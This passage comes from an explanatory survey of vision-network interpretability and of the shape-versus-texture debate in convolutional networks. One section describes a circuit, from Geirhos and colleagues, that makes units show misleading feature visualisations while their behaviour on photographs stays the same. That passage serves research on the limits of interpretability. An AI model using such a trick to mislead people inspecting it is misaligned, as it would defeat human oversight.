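None of these methods explains how a unit comes to respond as it does, so researchers read the weights to find out. With a 5 × 5 filter, 25 weights connect one unit to a unit in the next layer, and each weight determines how much activity at one position raises or lowers the later unit's activation. Once researchers know what the earlier unit responds to, they can read the 25 weights as a small diagram.

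*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies InceptionV1. It defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of units and often a single unit. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights between them.

The first layer consists mostly of edge and colour-contrast filters. The edge filter in the worked example near the start responds only when the dark side is on the left. InceptionV1 has many such filters in pairs with opposite signs. A second-layer unit that adds the outputs of both filters in a pair responds to an edge whichever side is dark. Third-layer units combine edges at neighbouring positions into lines and very small curves, and the fourth layer has larger but still rough curve detectors.

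The fifth layer, called mixed3b, has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation and for curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each detector's positive weights from the fourth-layer curve detector of the same orientation form an arc, so the fifth-layer detector is most active when short pieces of curve lie end to end along a longer curve. Its weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative.

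Three layers further up, a unit detects cars. Its weights from car-window units are positive at the top of its filter, and its weights from wheel units are positive at the bottom. It therefore responds to windows above wheels, so the position of the parts matters as well as their presence.

The evidence is strongest for the curve detectors, which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied for months in *Curve Detectors*. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves of the wrong orientation, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit under study. The categories separated cleanly by activation. The unit was active in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases. Curves and imperfect curves still accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, and further analysis found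 faint curves in many of the other images.

Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves to vary one property at a time. Some drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The response hardly depended on colour or brightness. It weakened as the curve turned away from the unit's preferred orientation, while the detector for the next orientation responded more strongly. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of a small network by hand, based on their account of how the detectors work. The network's responses approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and orientations.

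The reading of the unit as a curve detector would have been wrong if another common stimulus had activated it strongly, or if the handmade weights had failed to reproduce its responses. Olah and colleagues propose testing any claim to understand a circuit by using it to predict what happens when the circuit's weights change. For the car unit, one could remove the connections from the wheel units, or show it pictures with the wheels above the windows. If its activation barely fell, the reading of that unit would be wrong or at least badly incomplete. *Zoom In* reports no such test for the car unit, so the reading rests on the largest weights, and nobody has explained the many smaller weights that each unit also has.

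Barely perceptible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawn curves sometimes moved a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues saw similar fragility in the edge units of the second layer. They had varied only two properties of the drawings, and they suspected that an attacker who can change every pixel would find much worse cases. So a unit can detect curves and still be easy to disturb, and part of the network's fragility is already present a few layers above the pixels.

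### Units that respond to unrelated things

Many units are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One unit in a late layer of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualisations show whiskers, furry legs and shiny metal, which have no obvious property in common. Polysemantic units make weights very hard to interpret, because a connection between two units with five meanings each has 25 possible relations to account for.

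The car detector may help explain why some units respond to unrelated things. The next layer has no dedicated car unit, and the car feature is spread over several units that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. It works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, because later layers can then distinguish them by the pattern across many units. Some researchers suspect that superposition is also a cause of adversarial vulnerability.

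If features are spread over several units, it should be possible to recover them by looking at a whole layer at once. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. Let $x$ be the list of a layer's activations at one image position. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$
x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i ,
$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is present, and $b$ is a constant. There are several times as many directions as units. Training lowers the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the $f_i$, so that only a few features are active at once.

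Gorton trained such autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, using activations from ten positions in each ImageNet training photograph. The autoencoder for the curve-detecting layer had eight features for every unit. The ten known curve detectors in that layer leave some orientations without a dedicated unit. Cammarata and colleagues had already noticed that some units partly fill these gaps by responding to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton's features included curve detectors for several of the missing orientations, which responded to drawn curves much as the known units do.

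One of the double-curve units separated mainly into three features: a detector for each of the two curves and a leftover double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also means the features found depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton calls the work a very early report and supports it with examples, but does not measure how often such separations succeed.

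*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended the method to image encoders and to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, where changing the features changed the generated pictures. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied it to a recent convolutional network, ConvNeXt, that had been trained to identify types of aircraft. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but others still mixed unrelated things, and the features showed only roughly where in the image a part was.

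### Misleading visualisations and tests with people

Feature visualisation is vulnerable to deliberate deception. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that makes a unit behave one way on photographs and another way during visualisation. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. A separate classifier $E$ gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualisation, which is easy to recognise because it starts as noise. With a very large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

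$$
A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max\big(0,\, F - k(1 - E)\big) .
$$

On photographs, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$, so visualising the feather detector produces a picture of a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1. All the visualisations changed, but accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variation of the circuit made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

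The researchers also tested an unmodified network, InceptionV1. They fed its visualisation for each class back into the network and compared the resulting activations with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs from the same class would score 1 and two from different classes would score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third. The network therefore arrives at a high cat score for a synthetic "cat" largely through different activations from those produced by a photograph of a cat.

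Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well the images that most and least activate a unit can predict its response to other images. Suppose a unit's activation lies between 0 and 1, and we know which images produce its highest and lowest values. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Real units may behave more regularly than this worst case. The proof also applies only to evidence from those extreme images. The evidence for the curve detectors is stronger because it also includes drawn curves, weak activations and weights. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them.

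Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) measured how much people learn from these methods. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it, then had to say which of two new photographs activates it more. The study covered 767 units in nine networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on up to 400 million images.

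People chose correctly about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse with feature visualisations for every network tested with them. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest of the nine, and two of the newest designs scored lower. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bau and colleagues' finding of more concepts in deeper networks, because they counted distinct concepts across a whole layer. A layer with more units can cover more concepts without any single unit being easier to interpret. The count also rose when they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer.

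The 80% also overstates how well people can predict a unit's responses, because the two test photographs were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, drawn from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly but could predict little else about it. The study tested only single units, so people might do better with features recovered by a sparse autoencoder.

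### Features of standard and robust networks

If standard networks respond to noise-like patterns because nothing in their training prevents it, adversarial training should change what visualisation produces. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They looked at the 2,048 numbers from which the last layer computes the class scores, and called each one a "feature".

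In their first experiment, they took two unrelated photographs and changed the pixels of the first until its 2,048 numbers nearly matched those of the second. The result still looked almost the same as the first photograph when they used the standard network, but came to resemble the second when they used the robust one. The difference remained when they limited how much the pixels could change. The robust network's numbers came close to the target only when the allowed change was much larger than the limit used in training, so the effect of the training extends well beyond the small changes it covers directly.

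The second experiment maximised one feature at a time, without the usual constraints. The standard network produced images that looked meaningless or hardly differed from the starting image. The robust network produced recognisable patterns such as stripes, and the same pattern appeared whatever the starting image was. The photographs that most strongly activated the feature also contained the pattern. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people did significantly better with visualisations from a robust ResNet-50 than with those from a standard one, but still much worse than with photographs.

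The matching experiment shows that, in a standard network, a small change to the pixels of one photograph can give it nearly all the high-level features of another. An attacker can therefore activate a late unit without the picture containing what that unit responds to in ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that robust networks use features closer to those of human perception. But recognisable features do not make a network safe from attack, since even the best robust networks still misclassify many altered images.

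### Whether the label depends on the feature

Finding a wheel detector in a network shows that the network represents wheels, but not that it classifies an image as a car because of them. The label could depend mainly on the road surface or on patterns that no one has named. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers hold this view and consider interpretable features less important than uninterpretable ones.

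The number of detectors in a network does not reliably predict how well it performs. Bau and colleagues found that networks with more object detectors tended to do better on a new task, recognising human actions, but the best network had fewer than another of the same design. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

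Better evidence comes from removing parts of a network and measuring how the output changes. Sharma suppressed selected features of the aircraft classifier, measured the effect on the class scores, and concluded that at least some of the features contribute to the decision. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* removed connections from AlexNet separately for each of its 1,000 classes. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the remaining circuit can stand in for the original. This narrows down where the network computes a class, but it does not identify which properties of the image the remaining connections respond to. Identifying those properties requires changing them in the image and checking whether the label changes.

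## Experiments with altered images: texture, local shape and global shape

In an ordinary photograph, shape and texture nearly always support the same label. A picture of a cat shows a cat's outline, ears, eyes and fur, and a network could label it correctly using any of these. Researchers alter images to separate these cues. They can remove one cue, for example by smoothing away the fur, and measure how far accuracy falls. They can also put two cues in conflict, for example by replacing the cat's fur with elephant skin, and see which label the network gives.

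The two methods test different things. A network might label the elephant-skinned cat "elephant" but still recognise a cat whose fur is gone. Texture would then have more influence than shape when the two conflict, even though the network does not need texture to recognise cats. With either method, a network may fail simply because the altered images look unlike its training photographs.

Texture here means a pattern with roughly the same statistics across a region, such as fur or brickwork. Texture and local shape are not sharply distinct, since fur consists of small edges, and part of the dispute described below arises because researchers separate the two differently.

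### Classifying from small patches alone

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use global shape at all. They took a ResNet-50 and replaced many of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, so that units in the last convolutional layer have receptive fields of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. The result, called a BagNet, computes 2,048 features $\phi(x_p)$ for each small patch $x_p$ and averages the evidence over all $P$ patches:

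$$
z_i = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{p=1}^{P} w_i \cdot \phi(x_p)
$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $w_i$ is a list of learned weights. The formula does not include the position of a patch. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore give more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet is the percentage of images for which the right class is among the five with the highest scores. With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, each covering about 2% of the photograph, it reached 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 93%.

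The most influential patches explain some of this success. The BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people who catch a tench like to hold it up for the camera. They recognized book jackets by the text on them, and so confused them with printed T-shirts.

Small patches contain enough information for most of the ImageNet task. Brendel and Bethge tested in several ways whether ordinary networks also rely on such patches. In one test, they scrambled photographs with a texture synthesis method that keeps the statistics of local features. VGG-16, an older 16-layer convolutional network, scored 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the scrambled versions, which people found much harder to recognise. This test favours VGG-16 somewhat, because the method preserves statistics of a network's hidden activations. The method also does not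 work properly with ResNets.

Another test, which did not have this problem, compared the effect of masking many patches at once with the sum of the effects of masking each one alone. The two should be equal if patches contribute independently, as in a BagNet. For VGG-16 this was roughly true of image parts more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, distant parts interacted more. An ordinary ResNet-50 is therefore not just a BagNet, although the two have much in common.

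### Opposing shape and texture

In the best-known experiment in this area, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to combine 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures. The pictures came from 16 everyday categories, and four networks had classified all of them correctly. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one category and the texture of another.

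People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For both people and networks, Geirhos and colleagues discarded every answer that matched neither cue and computed

$$
\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}},
$$

where the two counts are the answers that matched the shape and the texture. People scored 95.9%. VGG-16 scored 17.2%, ResNet-50 22.1%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%. A cat with elephant skin was still a cat to people, but ResNet-50 called it an Indian elephant.

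Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether the same architecture could learn to use shape. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. BagNets did badly on the new images, so small patches had become much less useful for predicting the label. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

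| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The network trained on stylised images was also more robust to noise and changes of contrast, though not to blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this to its use of shape, but later work by Mummadi and colleagues suggested that training on stylised images can improve robustness independently of shape bias.

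Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the cause of texture bias in ordinary training. They concluded that data augmentation, the random changes made to each photograph during training before the network processes it, contributes to the bias. Adding blur to these changes, for example, raised shape bias more than changing the architecture did. They also found that hidden layers can still represent shape when the final label follows the texture, so a texture label doesn't prove that the network failed to extract shape.

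### Local and global shape

Experiments with cue-conflict images compare texture with shape, but don't separate local shape from global shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*.

They first ran their own cue-conflict test with simpler images. They filled each of 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and left the background plain. VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's label for 23 images, and the shape's label a higher probability for the other 17. Shape's label was the more probable for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The group's later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), says that the networks classified by texture in this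 test. That is too strong for a result of 23 to 17, especially since the network's first choice matched neither cue for most of the images.

VGG-19 recognised plain black silhouettes more often than these mixed images, and outline drawings less often. Its top five labels included the shape's label for eight of the 40 mixed images, 20 of the same 40 silhouettes in black, and two of 40 outline drawings. Changing the silhouettes from black to red reduced the number of correct answers from 20 to nine. People recognise such pictures easily.

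Baker and colleagues suspected that the networks had recognised the black silhouettes from fragments of contour. They took silhouettes the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. When they scrambled the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many local edges, people's accuracy fell to 28% while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they altered the fine detail of the contour but kept the overall shape, people still recognised the silhouettes easily, but the networks misclassified them.

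This is a clean double contrast, and it fits the BagNet results well. However, it comes from only two early networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, and the test had to be limited to the few silhouettes that they could recognise in the first place. A test on so few images cannot establish that such networks have no access at all to global shape.

### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, including the background, so the elephant skin covers all of a cue-conflict image while the shape of the cat occupies only one region. A network that adds up evidence from every position will receive far more evidence for the elephant than for the cat.

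*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested the effect of the background by masking it in the images that Geirhos and colleagues had used. The shape bias of an ordinary, unmodified ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%, and to 87.7% when the masked images were also half the size. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) gradually faded out the background texture, and shape bias increased in every model they tested. The original figure of 22% therefore depends partly on the images used.

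Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further problems in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of images. Agreement was 0.29 for the textures in the cue-conflict images and 0.73 for the shapes, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the textures were hard to recognise, which alone would push people towards answering by shape. The icons may have done so too, because they showed the outlines of the objects.

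The shape-bias score depends only on the ratio of shape to texture decisions, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score can also rise if a network gets worse at identifying textures but no better at identifying shapes. The usual test also considers only 16 categories. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all the ImageNet classes, the top choice matched the shape in 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%.

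Kim and colleagues built a replacement from 6,000 images, with ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. They scored each cue separately by the rank of the correct label, rather than using a ratio, so a correct label in second place earns 1/2 and one in hundredth place earns 1/100. On these images an ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The result is almost even partly because they chose the classes so that networks and people would recognise both cues well. Still, the large texture bias clearly depends on the choice of images.

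### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs in 16 categories, rather than putting cues in conflict. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid of tiles and shuffling them, and local shape by doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

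The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept on altered images. ViT and CLIP are vision transformers, which use attention to relate patches across the whole image instead of relying on local filters. CLIP was trained on images paired with captions.

| | Reduced texture | Disrupted global shape | Disrupted local shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
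| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1% | 79.5% | 21.7% |
| ViT | 92.1% | 93.0% | 63.6% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three quarters without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They suggest that the original cue-conflict result may have reflected this dependence on local shape, because the "textures" in those images also contained contours and parts. For a man-made object such as a bottle, the texture image often showed many copies of the object side by side.

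The three alterations differ in strength, however. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, but shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling could simply mean that shuffling does more damage.

Tile size also affects what these tests measure. In a 224-pixel photograph, the tiles of the 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide, which is often large enough to show a whole head or wheel. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on this version, so it hardly tests whether anyone needs global shape. The tiles of the 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel window, like that of the largest BagNet, fits entirely inside one of these tiles at only about 2% of its possible positions. Everywhere else it crosses a seam between unrelated tiles. Even a network that doesn't use the arrangement of parts could therefore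 lose much of its accuracy, so the 27.6% is evidence of dependence on local structure but only weak evidence about global shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for the difference in strength. They described each image by a fixed set of wavelet measurements, which record detail at several scales and do not come from any of the networks under test. They then computed how far apart the 16 categories lie compared with the spread within each category. If $J$ is that ratio, the damage done by an alteration is

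$$
\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}} .
$$

A value of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues used blur to reduce texture and a smooth warping of the image to disrupt shape. They applied each at many strengths and compared accuracy where the damage was about equal. All five convolutional networks were less accurate on blurred images than on warped ones, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. This is the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

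The matching is probably not the main reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which bends the image but keeps neighbouring parts next to each other. Before any matching, at one representative setting, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with warping, and three of the other four networks also kept more accuracy with warping. Blur removes fine contours as well as texture, so it may well damage local shape too. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models and measurements they used. The two studies together give no reliable ranking of texture and local shape.

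### Whether the cause is architectural

Kayyam defends the texture-bias hypothesis in a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. In the accompanying talk, *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), Kayyam objects that Burgert and colleagues' alterations remove neither cue completely, so what remains of one can distort the result for the other. Kayyam also accepts the criticism of the textured backgrounds in the earlier cue-conflict images and recommends the design of Baker and colleagues, which restricts texture to the object.

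Kayyam's own experiment uses simple pictures, 28 pixels on a side. Each training picture shows either a square filled with stripes or a circle filled with dots, at a random size and position. Shape and texture always agree, so either one is enough to solve the task. After training on 5,000 such pictures, the networks are tested on new pictures of the same kind, pictures with the textures swapped, pictures with texture only, and pictures with shape only.

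Nearly every answer was correct when texture and shape agreed. When textures were swapped, accuracy collapsed because the predicted labels followed the texture. Accuracy was also higher with texture alone than with shape alone, which again points to a reliance on texture. Kayyam attributes this to the architecture, because small receptive fields favour local statistics and pooling discards the exact positions of parts. On this account, more data or better augmentation will not fix the problem.

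The experiment shows that a network trained on two equally reliable cues can end up using almost nothing but texture. Texture is the easier cue in these pictures because any small window inside the figure reveals the stripes or dots, whereas a square differs from a circle of similar size mainly near the corners. The result is less informative about networks trained on photographs of a thousand kinds of object, where texture may not be as dominant. Kayyam repeated the test on textured versions of MNIST and of a similar set of clothing images, but those images are also tiny and simple.

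The comparison also included a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution, pooling or local receptive fields. Kayyam reports that the networks were consistently more accurate with texture alone than with shape alone. If a network without local filters shows the same preference, local filters cannot be the only cause.

One result does suggest that architecture affects how much a network relies on shape. A convolutional network that keeps only its strongest activations relied more on shape, with no change to the data or the loss. But this version did no better on the textured digits and clothing, and Kayyam doesn't present it as a solution. The talk recommends other designs, such as capsule networks, which represent how parts fit into a whole, and networks with feedback connections.

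Training also matters. Training a ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. Burgert and colleagues used a modern training recipe with the same architecture, and the accuracy that remained when local shape was disrupted rose from 28% to 62%. They also found that a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images depends much more on texture than one trained on ordinary photographs. Kayyam replies that such training changes a network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, and that the bias returns when the images change. Testing this claim requires a measure of global shape on which a network cannot score better just by using less texture.

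### The same patches in different arrangements

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) designed such a measure in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures, each pair from one set of 16 square patches. In one arrangement the patches form a wolf, for example, and in the other an elephant. Because the patches are the same, a model can tell the two pictures apart only by their arrangement.

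An image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step made the pairs. At each step, it computed one correction that made the picture more like a wolf and another that made the rearranged picture more like an elephant. It then put the second correction back into the original order and added it to the first. The set had 72 pairs from nine animal categories, all in the same black paint texture.

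A pair counts only if the network labels both pictures correctly. For $N$ pairs with pictures $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ and correct labels $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, the Configural Shape Score is

$$
\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[ f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \ \text{and} \ f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)} \Big],
$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both labels are right and 0 otherwise. A network that guesses among nine categories gets both right once in 81 attempts, or about 1.2% of the time. A network that looks only at the patches and ignores their order gives both pictures the same label, so it scores zero however well it recognises wolf fur. This is the main advantage over shape bias. Becoming less sensitive to texture does not raise the score.

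Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. An ordinary ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 pairs right (16.67%). The three BagNets got between one and four pairs, although the best of them classifies 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly with its first choice. Rearranging the patches creates new seams, and a network might have used local patterns there to tell the two pictures apart. The BagNets' low scores suggest that this doesn't work, because if it did, a BagNet with 33-pixel windows should have done much better.

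The most instructive comparison is between two vision transformers with the same basic design, ViT-B/16. One learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, and the other, SigLIP, learned to match images with text. They are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 76.35% and 74.96%, but the first scored 23.61% on the anagrams (17 pairs) and SigLIP scored 77.78% (56 pairs). High accuracy on photographs is therefore a poor guide to whether a network uses global shape, and attention across the whole image does not guarantee that it does. The two networks also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from text.

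Architecture also affects the score. Doshi and colleagues tested versions of the first transformer that encode the relative positions of patches instead of their absolute positions, and one such scheme raised the score from 23.61% to 51.38%. They also tested DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scores well on the anagrams. Its score fell sharply when they let patches in the middle layers exchange information only with close neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed exchange only between distant patches. This is direct evidence that the model combines information over long distances to recognise the arrangement.

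The pictures are synthetic, and the uniform black paint makes them unlike ordinary photographs. Doshi and colleagues respond that even low-scoring models can often classify one picture of a pair. The small number of pairs is not a serious problem, because scores on a set 20 times larger correlated almost perfectly with the original scores (r = 0.99).

Given these results, the disagreement over texture bias seems smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Burgert and colleagues found that an ordinary ResNet-50 depends on structure within small regions. Kayyam's paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, similarly attributes apparent shape bias to reliance on local fragments. Doshi and colleagues found that the same kind of network rarely recognises both arrangements of the same patches. All three papers agree that convolutional networks with ordinary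 training mostly use local information and make little use of the arrangement of the whole object. Baker and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2018.

Convolutional networks make little use of global shape, but they do make some. Twelve pairs is well above the one pair expected from guessing, and the car unit in InceptionV1 does respond to windows above wheels. Researchers still disagree about whether to call the local information texture or shape, and how much of the preference for it comes from the architecture. The evidence is against a purely architectural cause, since training changes the outcome so much. However, the highest anagram scores all belong to transformers, and nobody in this dispute has shown a convolutional network that matches them.

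### Adversarial training and shape

Adversarially trained networks have a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images than standard ones, but this does not show that their robustness comes from recognising whole objects, as people do. Doshi and colleagues tested ten ResNet-50s trained with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. Shape bias rose steadily with the budget, but the Configural Shape Score, which measures how well a network recognises global arrangement, did not improve.

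A network's shape bias can rise without any improvement in its ability to recognise shapes, because shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Suppose a network answers 20 of 100 cue-conflict images by shape and 70 by texture, which gives a shape bias of 22%. If training makes it worse at recognising texture, so that it answers only 20 by texture and still 20 by shape, its shape bias rises to 50%.

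Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different images and 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s. On the usual cue-conflict images, these networks had a significantly higher shape preference than the baseline, a larger increase than methods designed to teach shape produced. On the new images, the difference disappeared. When they scored shape and texture separately, adversarial training had not increased the use of either. Two independent tests therefore suggest that the higher shape bias of robust networks comes mostly from how researchers measure it.

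Training on stylised images likewise greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Doshi and colleagues also found that masking the background of the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as stylised training did. These results support Kayyam's view that training on altered images can change which cue determines a network's classification without teaching it to use global shape. The SigLIP result shows that other kinds of training can teach this far more effectively, at least in a transformer.

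Adversarial training makes a network much harder to fool without improving its recognition of how parts are arranged, so it cannot work mainly by correcting poor use of global shape. This limits the explanation that networks may be easy to fool because they ignore arrangement, which would mean an attacker only has to disturb many small, independent pieces of evidence. Engstrom and colleagues found recognisable patterns, such as stripes, in robust networks. These patterns fit the result, because a network can detect stripes more reliably and still ignore how the parts of an object fit together.

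A network that does use global shape might still be harder to attack. Across the 86 models, the Configural Shape Score correlated strongly with robustness to random noise (r = 0.81). But random noise is a much weaker test than an adversarial attack, and Doshi and colleagues did not compare their score with robustness to adversarial attacks.

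## Synthetic data and theory on how networks learn parts and wholes

Convolutional networks with ordinary training do badly on object anagrams, which are pictures that differ only in how their patches are arranged. Perhaps these networks are poor at learning how parts combine into wholes, or perhaps classifying photographs hardly requires it. It is hard to tell from photographs alone, because nobody has a full list of the parts in a photograph or knows which parts could replace one another without changing the label. Researchers who generate artificial data write the rules themselves, so they know the true parts at every level and can check whether a network has found them.

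### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, which generates inputs by replacing a class label with a group of high-level symbols, each of these with a group of lower-level symbols, and so on down to the input. In a picture, this would be like breaking a face into eyes and a mouth, and an eye into edges. The network receives only the lowest-level symbols and the class label.

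Several groups can stand for each symbol, and the generator picks one at random each time. Groups that stand for the same symbol are called synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the class. The rules are chosen at random, then stay fixed for the whole task. No group can stand for two different symbols, so each input has only one correct class.

Five numbers define a task. The last column gives a small example.

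| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $n_c$ | Number of classes | 8 |
| $v$ | Number of different symbols at each level | 8 |
| $m$ | Number of synonyms for each class or symbol | 8 |
| $s$ | Branching: number of symbols in a group | 2 |
| $L$ | Number of levels | 3 |

An input in this example has $s^L = 8$ symbols. At each level there are 64 possible pairs of symbols, and the rules divide them randomly into eight sets of eight, one set for each symbol or class on the level above. To generate an input, the program picks one of eight pairs for the class, then one for each of the two resulting symbols, then one for each of the four below. That makes seven choices among eight options, so each class has 8<sup>7</sup> inputs, and all eight classes together have 8<sup>8</sup>, or about 16.8 million. In general, with $d = s^L$ symbols in the input, the total is

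$$
P_{\max} = n_c \, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)} .
$$

### Learning which parts are interchangeable

Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks on different numbers of examples. The test error stayed high until the training set reached a certain size, then dropped steeply. They counted a task as learned when the error was a tenth of what guessing would give, which is 8.75% with eight classes. The number of examples needed was close to

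$$
P^* \approx n_c \, m^L .
$$

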